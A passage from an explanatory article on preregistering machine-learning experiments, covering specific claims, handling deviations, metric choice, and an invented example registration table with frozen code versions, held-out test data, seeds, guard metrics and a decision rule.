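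Vague plans are a more ordinary problem. Some of the students listed options they might try instead of making a decision, or named a metric without saying whether they would average it over classes. The best remedy is to register the test as a program that reads the results and prints "pass" or "fail". Writing the program and trying it on validation data will expose any gap in the plan, because the team can't code a decision it hasn't made. The claim should be specific too. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) explains that a more specific prediction makes for a more severe test, so "a gain of at least 0.3 points" is a better prediction to register than "an improvement".

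Preregistration allows any unplanned analysis as long as the team labels it exploratory. For problems that a team can foresee, Vaccaro suggests conditional rules, such as lengthening the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. Unforeseen problems will still arise, and *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (2025) reports that deviations are very common even in clinical trials with detailed plans. If the team finds a bug in its test program, it should publish both the registered result and the corrected one, and repeat the test on untouched data if the two disagree.

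Hofman and colleagues admit that a researcher can preregister a metric that is a poor guide to success in real use, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A team can lower the risk by checking beforehand, on a few existing configurations, whether the metric ranks them as users do, as Prolific did with four training recipes. But the team must still decide for itself which outcomes matter. If it discovers after the test that the metric was wrong, the registered result stands as reported, and the team has to wait until the next test to use a better one.

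### A model registration

The registration below is an invented example. It uses the earlier search over 100 configurations, where the winner's observed gain of 1.25 points shrank to an expected 0.45.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The winning training script gives higher accuracy than the script the search started from. |
| Frozen code | Winner: version 4e81c07. Baseline: version b92d5fa. Test program: version 07ac3e1. No edits after today. |
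| Trial count | 100 configurations in this search and 30 in an earlier one on the same validation data. Both logs attached, with all discarded scripts. |
| Test data | For each dataset, 14 batches as large as the validation set. A colleague outside the project holds them, and nobody has scored a model on them. |
| Seeds | 14 for each script, numbered 1001 to 1014 and not used in the search. Each seed has its own batch. |
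| Primary metric | Average accuracy of the winner minus that of the baseline. |
| Guard metrics | Accuracy on the rarest class may fall by at most 1 point. Peak memory may rise by at most 5%. |
| Held-out axes | A model twice as deep, and a second dataset, with the same seeds. |
| Decision rule | Adopt the winner if the 95% interval for the primary metric lies entirely above zero and the interval for each guard lies within its limit. Otherwise keep the baseline. Claim a gain on a held-out axis only if its interval also lies above zero. |
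| Failed runs | Restart once with the same seed. If the winner fails again, it fails the test. |
| Report | Every result listed here, whatever it is, and every deviation from this plan. |

The earlier power calculation gave 13 seeds, and the team added a 14th because it has to estimate the noise. Each seed gets its own batch of examples, so luck in the choice of examples averages out along with luck in training. The whole test takes 84 training runs, 28 for the original conditions and 28 for each held-out axis. This is fewer than the search used, although the deeper model will take longer to train.

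Readers can use the trial count to judge how much the search score overstated the gain. A higher count doesn't call for a stricter test of the winner on fresh data, because being chosen from many configurations gives it no advantage there.

If the winner is no better than the baseline, a team following this rule will adopt it at most 2.5% of the time. If the true gain is 0.45 points, the test on the primary metric will fail to detect it about one time in five. If the test narrowly fails and the team still believes the change helps, it can register a second test with more seeds and new data, but it then has to report both.
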